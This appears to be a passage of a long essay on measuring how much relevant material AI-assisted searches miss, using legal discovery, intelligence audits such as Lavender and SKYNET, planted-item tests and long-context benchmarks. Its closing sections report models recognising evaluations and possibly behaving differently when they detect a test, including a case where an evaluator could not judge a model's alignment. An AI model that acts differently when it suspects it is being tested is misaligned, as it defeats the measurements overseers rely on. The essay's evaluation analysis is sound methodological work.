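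The judge refused on 30 June. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from a law firm that advises companies on such reviews, reports that she held that the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production. *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, a ComplexDiscovery trade article written with AI assistance, points out that only LinkedIn had the data to measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that something was missing before they could get the figures that would help them do so.

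The judge also let LinkedIn narrow the collection with 25 search terms before the AI tool reviewed any documents. An elusion estimate would have covered only the 204,444 documents that remained. She noted that the plaintiffs had not argued that the terms were too narrow.

The order does not bind other courts, and two days later another judge in the district required more disclosure. Berman and colleagues report that in *FTC v. Uber* the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant. This let the regulator check the human judgments from which the software had learned, which it could not have done with an elusion figure alone.

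In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed before the review began on what to disclose, and the judge approved their plan on 7 July. They must disclose the AI model, all instructions to it, and the file types it does not examine, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). They must also sample the documents that the AI excludes, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*, published by the software vendor Exterro, quotes the order as saying that elusion "shall not exceed 3%". Twigger, who hosts a podcast on discovery law, adds that the plan also calls for recall and precision, and for controls on combining search methods, because the losses from each method can add up.

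The 3% limit on elusion would be almost meaningless in the smuggling case. It would allow the system to miss about 300,000 messages, but only 0.008% of the corpus is relevant, so even a system that marked nothing as relevant would pass. The other requirements in *Cerebras*, especially reporting recall, would do more to reveal such a failure.

A margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. The figure 2,399 comes from this calculation, and Yang and colleagues say lawyers developed an "odd fixation" on it. Even if a sample of that size from the smuggling corpus contained no missed messages, the corpus could still contain about 12,500 of them.

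Lawyers also disagree about which measure to use and how large the sample should be. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case summarised by the law firm Sidley, the parties disputed whether to test a search by recall or by elusion. One side wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and the other wanted 95% with a margin of 5. For a simple proportion such as elusion, the first proposal would need a sample of about 3,400 documents and the second about 385.

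The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been more cautious about AI as the final reviewer. In December 2025, it declined either to require or to forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal considered AI acceptable as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

### The conditions behind the numbers

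All these calculations assume that the question stays the same. If the analyst in the smuggling case later asks about a second port, some sampled messages that reviewers judged irrelevant may become relevant, and someone has to judge the sample again. In a case against the insurer Cigna, a *Joint Stipulation* (2025) lets the company use one validation sample in two lawsuits. Reusing the labels as well as the documents would work only if both lawsuits defined relevance the same way. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise lawyers to consider validating again if the model, its instructions or the collection changes substantially. An intelligence corpus may grow every day, and a sample covers only the messages on the list when the agency drew the sample.

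The formulas also treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. To reduce bias, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge the sample without knowing what the system decided. The reviewers can then recheck the disagreements and change their verdicts, as long as they log every change. These steps do not catch coded messages that both the reviewers and the system misread.

Finally, recall and elusion give every relevant document equal weight. This is often reasonable in a contract lawsuit, where many emails may describe the same events. It is less reasonable in the smuggling case, where a single missed message could be the only one that names the second port.

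## Where sampling and audits fail

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the messages that the system set aside in the smuggling case and find nothing relevant. The agency may then argue that the audit sample was clean, so the analysis is sound. A clean sample of that size still leaves room for about 10,000 missed messages. Even a much larger one would support the conclusion only on five further premises:

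1. Every missed message matters about equally.
2. The reviewers judge the sampled messages correctly.
3. The sample comes from the material in which omissions would lie.
4. Any test on known cases uses enough of them.
5. The people under surveillance do nothing to defeat the search.

### One decisive message

Suppose only one of the 10 million messages names the second port, and the system set it aside. A random sample of n messages from a corpus of N has an n/N chance of including that message, which is 0.03% for a sample of 3,000. Reviewers would have to read 9.5 million messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

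Repetition makes the task easier. If k messages name the port, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ.

If there are ten such messages, reviewers need a sample of about 2.6 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there are a hundred, they need about 295,000. Random sampling is therefore much better for finding a fault that affects thousands of messages, such as a translation model that fails on one dialect, than for finding one important message.

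*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues, from a mathematical analysis and observations of two document collections, that the relevant documents a search misses seldom contain a significant topic absent from those it finds. Even when a search finds only half of the relevant documents, the paper estimates that the rest would contain a new topic in less than 5% of cases.

This is plausible for a contract dispute, where colleagues discuss the same events in many emails. If a search has a 50% chance of finding each message, independently of the others, it will miss all five messages on a topic only about 3% of the time. But it will miss a topic that appears in one message half the time. And if all five messages use the same code word, the chances are not independent, because a search that misses one will probably miss the rest. Smugglers who tell only two people about the second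 port will write few messages about it, so the argument is weakest for the facts they guard most closely.

### Reviewers' mistakes

When relevant messages are very rare, most of the messages that even a careful reviewer flags will be irrelevant. Suppose one message in 100,000 is relevant and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant ones. For every 100,000 messages, the reviewer will flag about 1,000 irrelevant ones and at most one relevant one.

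In the smuggling case, suppose the system found 400 relevant messages and missed another 400. A sample of 3,000 set-aside messages would contain, on average, 0.12 relevant ones, and the same reviewer would wrongly mark about 30 as relevant. If the agency accepted these verdicts, it would estimate elusion at 1% and conclude that the system had missed about 100,000 messages. It would then calculate a recall of 0.4%, when the true figure was 50%.

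A statistician can subtract the reviewer's error rate only if the agency knows it very precisely. The difference between error rates of 1% and 1.1% is 10,000 messages across the corpus, 25 times the number the system missed.

Reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a review by the law firm Redgrave of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Junior contract lawyers judged all the documents, and an expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers had judged relevant.

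These percentages imply that about 148 of the 1,000 documents were called relevant by at least one side, but only about 48 by both. The overlap, which is the second number divided by the first, is 0.32. By the expert's standard, the junior lawyers also wrongly accepted about 8% of the irrelevant documents. This error rate should be lower for intercepts, since most of them plainly have nothing to do with smuggling, but assuming 1% is hardly pessimistic.

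In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When one expert judged the same documents at two different times, the overlap ranged from 0.602 to 0.806. If the expert marked the same number of documents each time, 75 to 89% of the documents marked the first time were marked again. A system that copied the expert's first judgments perfectly would therefore have a measured recall of only 75 to 89% against the second set.

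Cormack and Grossman stress that two reviewers can disagree without either being unreasonable. Such disagreement can still change the result of a comparison. Redgrave had reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for older ranking software, but the figure for the older software included only documents that the junior lawyers had also accepted. With all of the software's selections counted, its recall was 97%, although it had selected about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman developed competing methods that do well in their analysis, but this comparison does not depend on them.

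An agency can correct most messages wrongly marked relevant by having a senior analyst recheck the 30 that the first reviewer marked. But if nobody rechecks the other 2,970, any relevant messages the first reviewer overlooked will stay uncounted, so the corrections can only lower the estimate of missed messages. If reviewers overlook 34% of relevant messages and find none in a sample of 3,000, there could still be as many as about 15,000 missed messages, compared with 10,000 if reviewers overlooked nothing. If they overlook every message in a certain code, even finding nothing in the whole corpus would not rule out such messages.

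Knowing earlier verdicts may also influence reviewers. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues, and warns that nobody can put a limit on the resulting error. If a sample contains only messages that the system set aside, its reviewers know that the system rejected every one. The agency can hide the system's verdicts by mixing in messages that it marked as relevant.

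### The reported check of Lavender

A well-conducted audit can still sample the wrong material. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call, describes such a check during Israel's war in Gaza. The investigation relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had first-hand experience using AI to generate targets. Israel's military disputes their account.

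According to the officers, Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists and, the officers said, no longer required anyone to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to check that the person was a man.

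The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that AI selects targets. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom its forces may attack. IDF rules require an analyst to identify each target, an authorised officer to approve the identification, and a commander to decide on the strike. The statement gives no accuracy figures.

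RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully assess the disputed claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Reporting by The Washington Post partly supports the officers' account. Two people familiar with the programme told the newspaper that, at the start of the war, the IDF cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to validate a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must approve any recommendation.

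If the check took place as +972 Magazine describes, its main flaw was that a sample could estimate the error rate but not identify everyone who was wrongly marked. Sample size was a lesser problem, because a random sample of 300 that found 90% accuracy would be within about 3 or 4 percentage points of the true figure. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. Any of those errors could lead to the deaths of a civilian and his family, so the sample could not justify dropping the check on each person.

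The check measured precision, the share of flagged people whom Lavender had flagged correctly. It could not measure recall, the share of all militants whom Lavender had flagged, because the sample included only flagged people. A system with 90% precision could find nearly every militant or only one in ten. To estimate how many Lavender missed, the staff would have needed to investigate a sample of the roughly two million people it had not flagged. An agency would make the same mistake in the smuggling case if it checked 300 of the 500 flagged messages and called the search complete.

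The reported 90% would also apply only to the threshold and definitions in force when the sample was checked. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. He also said that the definition of a Hamas operative was sometimes broader and that the system then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that developers had included such workers in the training data. If the people checking the sample also counted them as operatives, they would have accepted many of the same mistakes.

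An auditor also needs to know which findings came from a machine. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic recommendations from those based on human sources. Without such labels, an auditor cannot sample the machine's findings from the reports and measure their error rate separately.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

A test on known cases can measure recall, but agencies often have too few known cases. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran such a test for SKYNET, a programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in mobile phone records from Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the NSA's June 2012 slides on the test.

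The NSA analysed about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It used 80 features of each phone's behaviour, such as how often it travelled, to look for phones that resembled those of seven known couriers. In each test, the analysts withheld one courier, trained a model on the other six and on randomly selected phones, and checked how highly the model ranked the withheld courier. They assumed that the randomly selected phones did not belong to couriers.

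The best early model, at a setting that missed half of the known couriers, wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this would be about 99,000 of the 55 million phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones, at the same miss rate.

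The model found about half of the seven known couriers, but seven is too few to establish its recall, the share of all couriers it would find. If it found three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 82%, and if it found four, from about 18 to 90%. These intervals are valid only if the seven were a random sample of all couriers. The NSA already knew about them, so they may have been easier to find than the rest.

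Another of the slides' measures shows how little seven cases can establish. The analysts divided one by each withheld courier's position in the model's ranking, then averaged the results. The average fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 when they added the new training examples, so the ranking got worse even as the false alarm rate improved. A model could score 1/14 by ranking one courier second and the other six nowhere near the top.

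The improved model's top 500 also included 21 phones the NSA was already targeting for surveillance, where a random ranking would have put fewer than one. The slides present this as a sign that the work was on the right track. The result suggests the model had found a real pattern, but it measures agreement with the agency's existing suspicions. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who happened to travel like them.

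One high-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, the slides describe him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who visits militants for interviews might travel much as a courier does, so the model could rank him highly for his travel whether or not the accusation was true.

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model. He also called any assessment worthless if it used the same records for both. According to the slides, the analysts withheld each courier during testing, so this second objection does not apply to the couriers as described. Ball was milder in later comments to SC Magazine, calling the type of model good but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

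In the same article, Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise replied that the algorithm probably only advised human analysts. A second NSA presentation on SKYNET, also published by The Intercept, partly supports him because it lists courier models alongside several other methods of analysis. The slides also describe the results as preliminary, and Popular Science cautions that nobody outside the agency knows whether the NSA refined or abandoned the model.

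The reply eases the concern about false alarms, because an analyst can reject a phone that the model wrongly flags. It does much less to address missed couriers, because the model would never pass their phones to the analyst. Under the rule by Lewis and colleagues, a claim of 80% recall requires at least 14 relevant items, all of them found, and the NSA had seven.

### People who do not want to be found

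Sampling theory developed for data that does not change in response to the search. In a lawsuit, most employees wrote their emails before anyone thought of searching them, but smugglers and armed groups expect surveillance and change how they communicate.

According to The Washington Post, Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, to mean a bomb. Israeli software could not tell these coded conversations from ones about fruit. Flagging every mention of the word would have overwhelmed the analysts, so knowing the code did not solve the problem.

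An internal audit found that some of the Israeli systems misinterpreted important Arabic slang, according to two former senior military leaders. An audit can expose such errors when the reviewers interpret the language better than the software does, but not when both take a coded message, such as the one about the fruit, for ordinary talk.

An audit also goes out of date when people change their behaviour. If the smugglers start sending photographs of handwritten notes in April, a clean sample of text messages from March doesn't show whether the system can read the notes. Civilians change their behaviour too. The Washington Post reports that frequent changes of phone number could raise a person's Lavender score, but one of +972 Magazine's sources said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. A pattern that separates militants from civilians in peacetime may therefore fail when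 civilians have to flee.

Planted material can raise the recall that an audit measures. Suppose the system finds 400 of 800 relevant messages, a recall of 50%. The smugglers then send 1,000 messages in plain language about a shipment through a port they do not intend to use. The system finds all of them, and the reviewers accept them as relevant. Measured recall rises to 1,400 out of 1,800, or 78%, but the system has found no more genuine messages and the analyst now has a false lead. Adversaries may also try to manipulate the AI that reads the messages, so its average performance may not apply to material they control.

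### What better sampling gains

An agency can improve its chances of finding mistakes with stratified sampling if it reads more messages from the groups where mistakes are likely. It can group messages by source, language or the score that the system gave them. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains that such information can make estimates of recall more accurate, but warns that errors are particularly serious when a group is large and few of its members are relevant.

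Grouping messages by language before sampling ensures reviewers see enough from each language. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million messages are in one dialect. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 of them. If the translation model garbled 5% of those 50,000 messages, the reviewers would have only a 54% chance of seeing a garbled one. If they reviewed 300 messages from the dialect, they would almost certainly see several.

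Grouping messages by score directs reviewers to the doubtful ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) applies this approach to online comments. It builds a keyword filter and aims to estimate how many toxic comments the filter misses, without labelling every comment. To do this, it compares ways of using a classifier, a program that scores comments, to group them and decide how many to label from each group. It then uses the method to produce an estimate for content moderation on Reddit.

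In the smuggling case, suppose 100,000 of the set-aside messages scored just below the threshold and contain 300 of the 400 missed messages. The other 9.9 million scored much lower and contain the remaining 100. The agency can read only 3,000 messages. The table compares a simple random sample with one that takes 2,000 from the near-threshold group and a random 1,000 from the low-scoring group.

| | Simple random sample | Weighted towards doubtful messages |
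|---|---|---|
| Missed messages the sample contains on average | 0.12 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one missed message in the sample | 11% | over 99% |
| Chance of including one particular doubtful message | 0.03% | 2% |
| Chance of including one particular low-scoring message | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Possible misses in the low-scoring group if its part of the sample is clean | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

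For the same amount of reading, the weighted sample contains about 50 times as many missed messages on average. The agency can study them for new code words and faults in its search. It can also estimate how many missed messages remain if it correctly weights each one it finds. Each sampled message from the doubtful group represents 50 messages, so finding six missed messages there implies a total of about 300, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 650.

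The estimate for the low-scoring group is much less certain. Each message sampled there represents 9,900, so finding one relevant message would add that many to the estimated total. Even if the sample contained no relevant messages, the group could still contain about 30,000. If the agency reported only the result for the doubtful group, its estimate would look precise but leave out 99% of the set-aside messages.

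The random part of the sample is still worth keeping because it gives every message in the low-scoring group some chance of inspection, including those affected by a fault nobody has thought of. When reviewers choose extra messages, they can target only the sources, languages and scores they already suspect. If the agency read only those messages, the others would have no chance of inspection, and it could not generalize its results to them.

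Weighting does not help with a message that the system confidently misjudged. If the system mistook the coded message about the second port for small talk and gave it a very low score, the message is in the group that reviewers sample least. Its chance of inspection falls from 0.03% in the simple random sample to 0.01%. Sorting by source or language would raise that chance only if the agency sampled the message's source or language more heavily, and the smugglers can avoid this by using an ordinary phone and a common language.

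## Testing with planted items and past cases

An agency learns little from random samples of the set-aside messages when relevant messages are rare, because almost everything the reviewers read is irrelevant. The agency can instead write some relevant messages itself, insert them into the corpus and count how many the system finds. The agency knows which messages it added, so nobody has to read the corpus.

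If the system finds s of S planted messages, its estimated recall for such messages is s/S. Suppose the agency plants 60 messages in the smuggling case and the system finds them all. A system that missed 5% of such messages would still find all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the agency can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 5%. If the system finds only 57, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 14%.

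Planting takes far less work than sampling. Reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 175,000 messages to find the 14 relevant ones needed to test a claim of 80% recall, but an analyst could write 14 in a day. However, the result applies only to messages like the planted ones, and the calculation treats each planted message as an independent trial. If all 60 planted messages contain the word "gyroscope", one query may find them all, and the test is then little more than a single trial.

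The agency can also use planted messages to find where a pipeline loses material. It inserts them where the collection systems deliver their files and tracks their identifiers through the logs. At the invented loss rates used earlier, about 57 of the 60 planted messages would survive ingestion, 51 would reach the model and 41 would get a mark.

### Software faults and airport baggage

Software engineers call this method fault seeding. Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM, proposed inserting known errors into a program at random and then testing it for both the inserted errors and the original ones. If testers find n original errors and s of the S inserted ones, the estimated number of original errors is

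N = n × S/s.

If the system finds 400 relevant messages and 48 of 60 planted ones (80%), Mills's estimate of the total is 500, so the system has missed about 100. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for this estimate. With only 60 planted messages, the limits are wide. The uncertainty in the 80% figure alone allows a total from about 450 to 590.

The formula badly underestimates the total if the planted items are easier to find than the real ones. If the system finds 57 of the 60 planted items and 400 real messages, the formula puts the total at 421 relevant messages, which implies that the system missed 21. If the corpus really holds 800, the system missed 400. In software testing, this problem is worst near the end, because the remaining errors are the ones that every earlier test failed to expose, and it is very hard to invent others like them.

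Airports use threat image projection to test baggage screeners. The system inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

The planted images are also meant to improve detection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites earlier research that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become more inclined to call a bag safe. Planted images make threats more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Other research links feedback to motivation, and motivation to better performance on mental tasks. The case that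 planted images improve detection is therefore plausible but indirect. Hit rates of about 80 to 90% on planted images do not show what share of real weapons screeners find.

Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images from one European airport, where the hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images with a threat among loose items in a tray and 8% for images with a threat in a bag. Images of cluttered bags with overlapping objects looked realistic more often than images of other bags. If screeners find unrealistic images more easily, the hit rate overstates how well they would detect a carefully hidden bomb.

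Planted messages could help the people who check a language model's work. Reviewers who read 3,000 set-aside messages may not find a single relevant one, and planting a few relevant messages among them would show how many the reviewers overlook. Planting would not improve the performance of a model that judges each message in a separate call, because a long run of irrelevant messages does not affect its later judgments.

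### Needles in haystacks

Developers of language models adopted planted items in 2023, when Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes the version in common use. Testers take essays by the investor Paul Graham, insert a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and ask the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They vary the length of the text and the position of the sentence. Lucie, a small model with 7 billion weights, at first failed on longer texts, but after further training it found the sentence at every position in texts of up to 34,000 tokens.

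Leading models now pass such tests at much greater lengths. In *LEAPS* (2026), commercial models scored close to the maximum on most simple recall tasks with 512,000 tokens of input. One reason is that the planted sentence stands out from its surroundings, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out. Another is that standard language models can compare the question with every earlier word in the input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) attributes their nearly lossless recall to this ability. In that paper's tests, designs that compress the earlier text did far worse.

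*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes a further clue, shared words, by using sentences with almost no words in common with the question. In one example, a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, so the model has to know that brandade contains fish. Small models do poorly at this even with short texts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of input and 17.2% with 32,000 (*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, 2026).

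*UNREAL* (2026) reports that scores on *NOLIMA* fall further when the passages around the planted item are ones that a search returned for the question than when they are random. In an AI pipeline, a search selects everything the model reads, so a test with random filler will probably overstate the system's performance.

Other recent tests require a model to combine planted facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that require two facts hidden among thousands of unrelated ones. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) uses the reference lists of real scientific papers, mostly too recent for the models to have seen in training. The model has to work out whether a chain of citations connects two papers, which of several papers a chain reaches, or how many it reaches. Several chains lead away from each starting paper, so the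 model must also follow chains that don't lead to the answer.

| Test | Model | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence with few shared words (Modarressi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 99.3% with short texts | 69.7% with 32,000 tokens |
| Two facts among unrelated ones (Banerjee and colleagues) | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash | at least 98% with 10,000 characters | at least 98% with 1 million characters |
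| Chains of citations (Tran and Saparov) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83 to 87% with up to 16 papers in the chain | 59% with 32 papers |
| Chains of citations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% with 8 papers | 54% with 32 papers |
| Chains of citations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% with 4 papers | 52% with 32 papers |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, while the models in the last three rows are from 2026. Tran and Saparov used at most 100 questions per setting, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

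The high scores for two facts depend on how much the facts differed from the filler. When Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts in book text, following *NOLIMA*, GPT-5 correctly cited the first 95% of the time and the second 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly cited them 65% and 21% of the time. A model that misses the second fact may still give the right answer from general knowledge, but an analyst checking its citations would see only half of the evidence.

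The model also needs to receive the facts. In a separate test on 609 news articles, Banerjee and colleagues used questions whose answers depended on two to four facts in different articles. The ten passages that a semantic search ranked highest included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but included all the needed facts for only 19%. An agency that pastes planted messages straight into the model's input tests how well the model reads them but skips the search, which is probably the step that loses the most facts.

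*GraphNIAH* also provides evidence on the reliability of negative findings. With chains of 16 or more papers, both GPT-5.6 models answered "no" to almost every question about whether two papers were connected. Tran and Saparov then gave multiple-choice questions an extra option, always wrong, that none of the papers was reachable. Accuracy fell from 68% to 14% for the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also produced about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Luna apparently stopped searching early once "none" was available.

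An agency can test directly whether the system misses relevant messages. If the system reports that nobody in the network mentioned a second port, the agency can add a few messages that do mention one to a copy of the corpus and ask again. If the system still finds no mention, its original finding is very weak evidence that there was none.

### A planted message and a real one

All these estimates depend on planted messages being about as hard to find as real ones. If the agency has a language model write a message about missile parts, that message may be easier to find than a real one from a smuggler who speaks in dialect and code.

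| Step | Planted message | Real message |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Typed in the standard language | Spoken on a poor line, and the software mishears two words |
| Retrieval | Names the port and the parts, as the query does | Mentions only that the fruit comes Thursday |
| Reading | States a complete fact | Makes sense only with another message that explains the code |

Suppose 800 messages are relevant, half plain and half coded, and the system finds 98% of the plain ones and 10% of the coded ones. It finds 392 plain messages and 40 coded ones, a recall of 54%. If all 60 planted messages are plain, the system will find about 59 of them, and the agency would report a recall of about 98%. The system has a 30% chance of finding all 60.

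The agency can get a better estimate by planting 60 messages of each kind and keeping the results separate. The system would find about 59 of the plain ones and 6 of the coded ones. Dividing the number of real messages found by the rate at which the system finds planted messages of the same kind (392 by 0.98 and 40 by 0.10) gives the correct total of 400 for each kind, although a rate based on 6 successes is very uncertain. The correction fails if the system finds no coded messages, because there is then nothing to divide.

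Making the coded messages realistic is harder. Existing benchmarks help somewhat with language. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) runs needle tests in 26 languages and tells the model that the needle may be absent, but it hides the needles in published books, which are very different from transcribed telephone calls. The length of the planted messages may also matter, since *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) finds that smaller needles are harder to find, and intercepted messages are often short.

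Model-written messages may also have a recognisable style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. For genuine conversations, about 11% of the variation in the verdicts depended on which AI model had written the replies, mostly because of its style. Intercepts are a different kind of text, but this result is a good reason to avoid using one model to write every planted message.

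The agency's own closed cases are a better source. Staff can take real intercepts, change the names, dates and places, and have native speakers record them as calls, so that the planted items also go through transcription. The agency can then mix these with ordinary intercepts and ask experienced linguists to pick out the planted ones, much as the screeners rated the X-ray images. If the linguists do better than chance, the planted messages need more work. Messages that pass this test look real to the linguists, but the system may still find them more easily than real ones. The agency can plant only codes that it has broken or can imagine, and the smugglers may now be using a different one.

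### Replaying past cases

An agency can replay a case whose outcome it knows instead of inventing messages. It restores its files as they stood on an earlier date, asks the system the question analysts faced then, and compares the answer with what investigators later established. The messages are real, so they include dialect and transcription errors and are mixed in with irrelevant ones. A replay can also test whether the system connects fragments, as it would have to with the 2009 reports on Abdulmutallab.

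Any current model was probably trained on accounts of the Abdulmutallab case, so it may connect the father's warning with the unnamed Nigerian by recalling the answer. Researchers who test AI forecasts on past events have the same problem, and telling the model to ignore what happened later does not solve it. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model given that instruction may leave later events out of its stated reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) adds that models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent. Its method breaks the model's reasoning into single claims and checks whether each was available at the time. This would catch a recalled fact in the stated reasoning but could miss one that was left out.

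With enough cases, an agency can measure how much a model gains from having seen the outcomes in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares a model's errors on questions settled before its training data ends with its errors on questions settled afterwards, and adjusts for the questions' difficulty. An agency with a handful of past plots could not estimate the gain with any precision. It also cannot assume that a model with no memory of the outcome would score 50% on yes-or-no questions. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) warns against this assumption in tests on economic texts. Its results did not settle whether larger models remember more than a small one.

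Cases that never became public, or that ended after the model's training, are much safer to use. Even then, the wording of a question can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how people who write questions about the past already know what turned out to matter. For example, if a replay of the Abdulmutallab case includes the question of whether al-Qaida's branch in Yemen is sending someone to the United States, it gives the model the hypothesis that analysts neglected in 2009. A fairer test would use the questions analysts wrote at the time.

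A second objection is that the agency can replay only the cases that somebody eventually discovered. Suppose there were 100 plots, half discussed in plain language and half in code, and investigators learned of 25 of the plain ones and 5 of the coded ones. If the system detects 90% of the plain plots and 20% of the coded ones, it will detect about 78% of the 30 known plots but only 55% of all 100. Known cases are disproportionately the kind that people can find, and this may have been true of the seven couriers in the SKYNET test. Some plots came to light only because an attack took place, so the test can include cases that analysts missed beforehand, but it still leaves out plots that failed quietly or succeeded without a trace.

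Past cases also tend to be ones in which something happened. The *Pitfalls* paper makes this point about questions drawn from the news, which seldom reports that an unremarkable event did not occur. A system that warned of an attack every day would detect every plot in a collection of past attacks. The agency therefore also has to test the system on data from ordinary weeks and count the false alarms.

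### Models that recognise tests

In 2024, the model Claude 3 Opus commented on a planted sentence during a retrieval test, suggesting that it had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues have since used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions to measure how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families.

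Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they notice one unasked or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models have this ability without being prompted. In six models, a simple statistical test on the models' internal values could separate test prompts from real ones. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

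If a model recognises planted messages, the measured recall could be too low or too high. The model might set the planted messages aside as fakes, or it might notice the test and read everything more carefully than it would in ordinary work. The agency can check for more careful reading by running the system several times with the planted messages and several times without them, and comparing how many real messages it marks. A difference larger than the normal variation between runs would suggest that the planted messages had changed the search. A model that judges each message in a separate call has less chance to notice a pattern than an agent that reads hundreds of them in a row.

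### Keeping planted messages out of real reports

A planted message is false intelligence that the agency has deliberately placed in its own files. If one reached a real report, officers might act on it, as the US military nearly did after the false report about the Chinese ship. *What Is Software Bug Seeding?*, a blog post from the testing company QATestLab, warns of a similar risk in software, where testers often forget to remove the errors they inserted. It advises putting the errors only in separate copies of the program and checking twice, before release, that they are gone.

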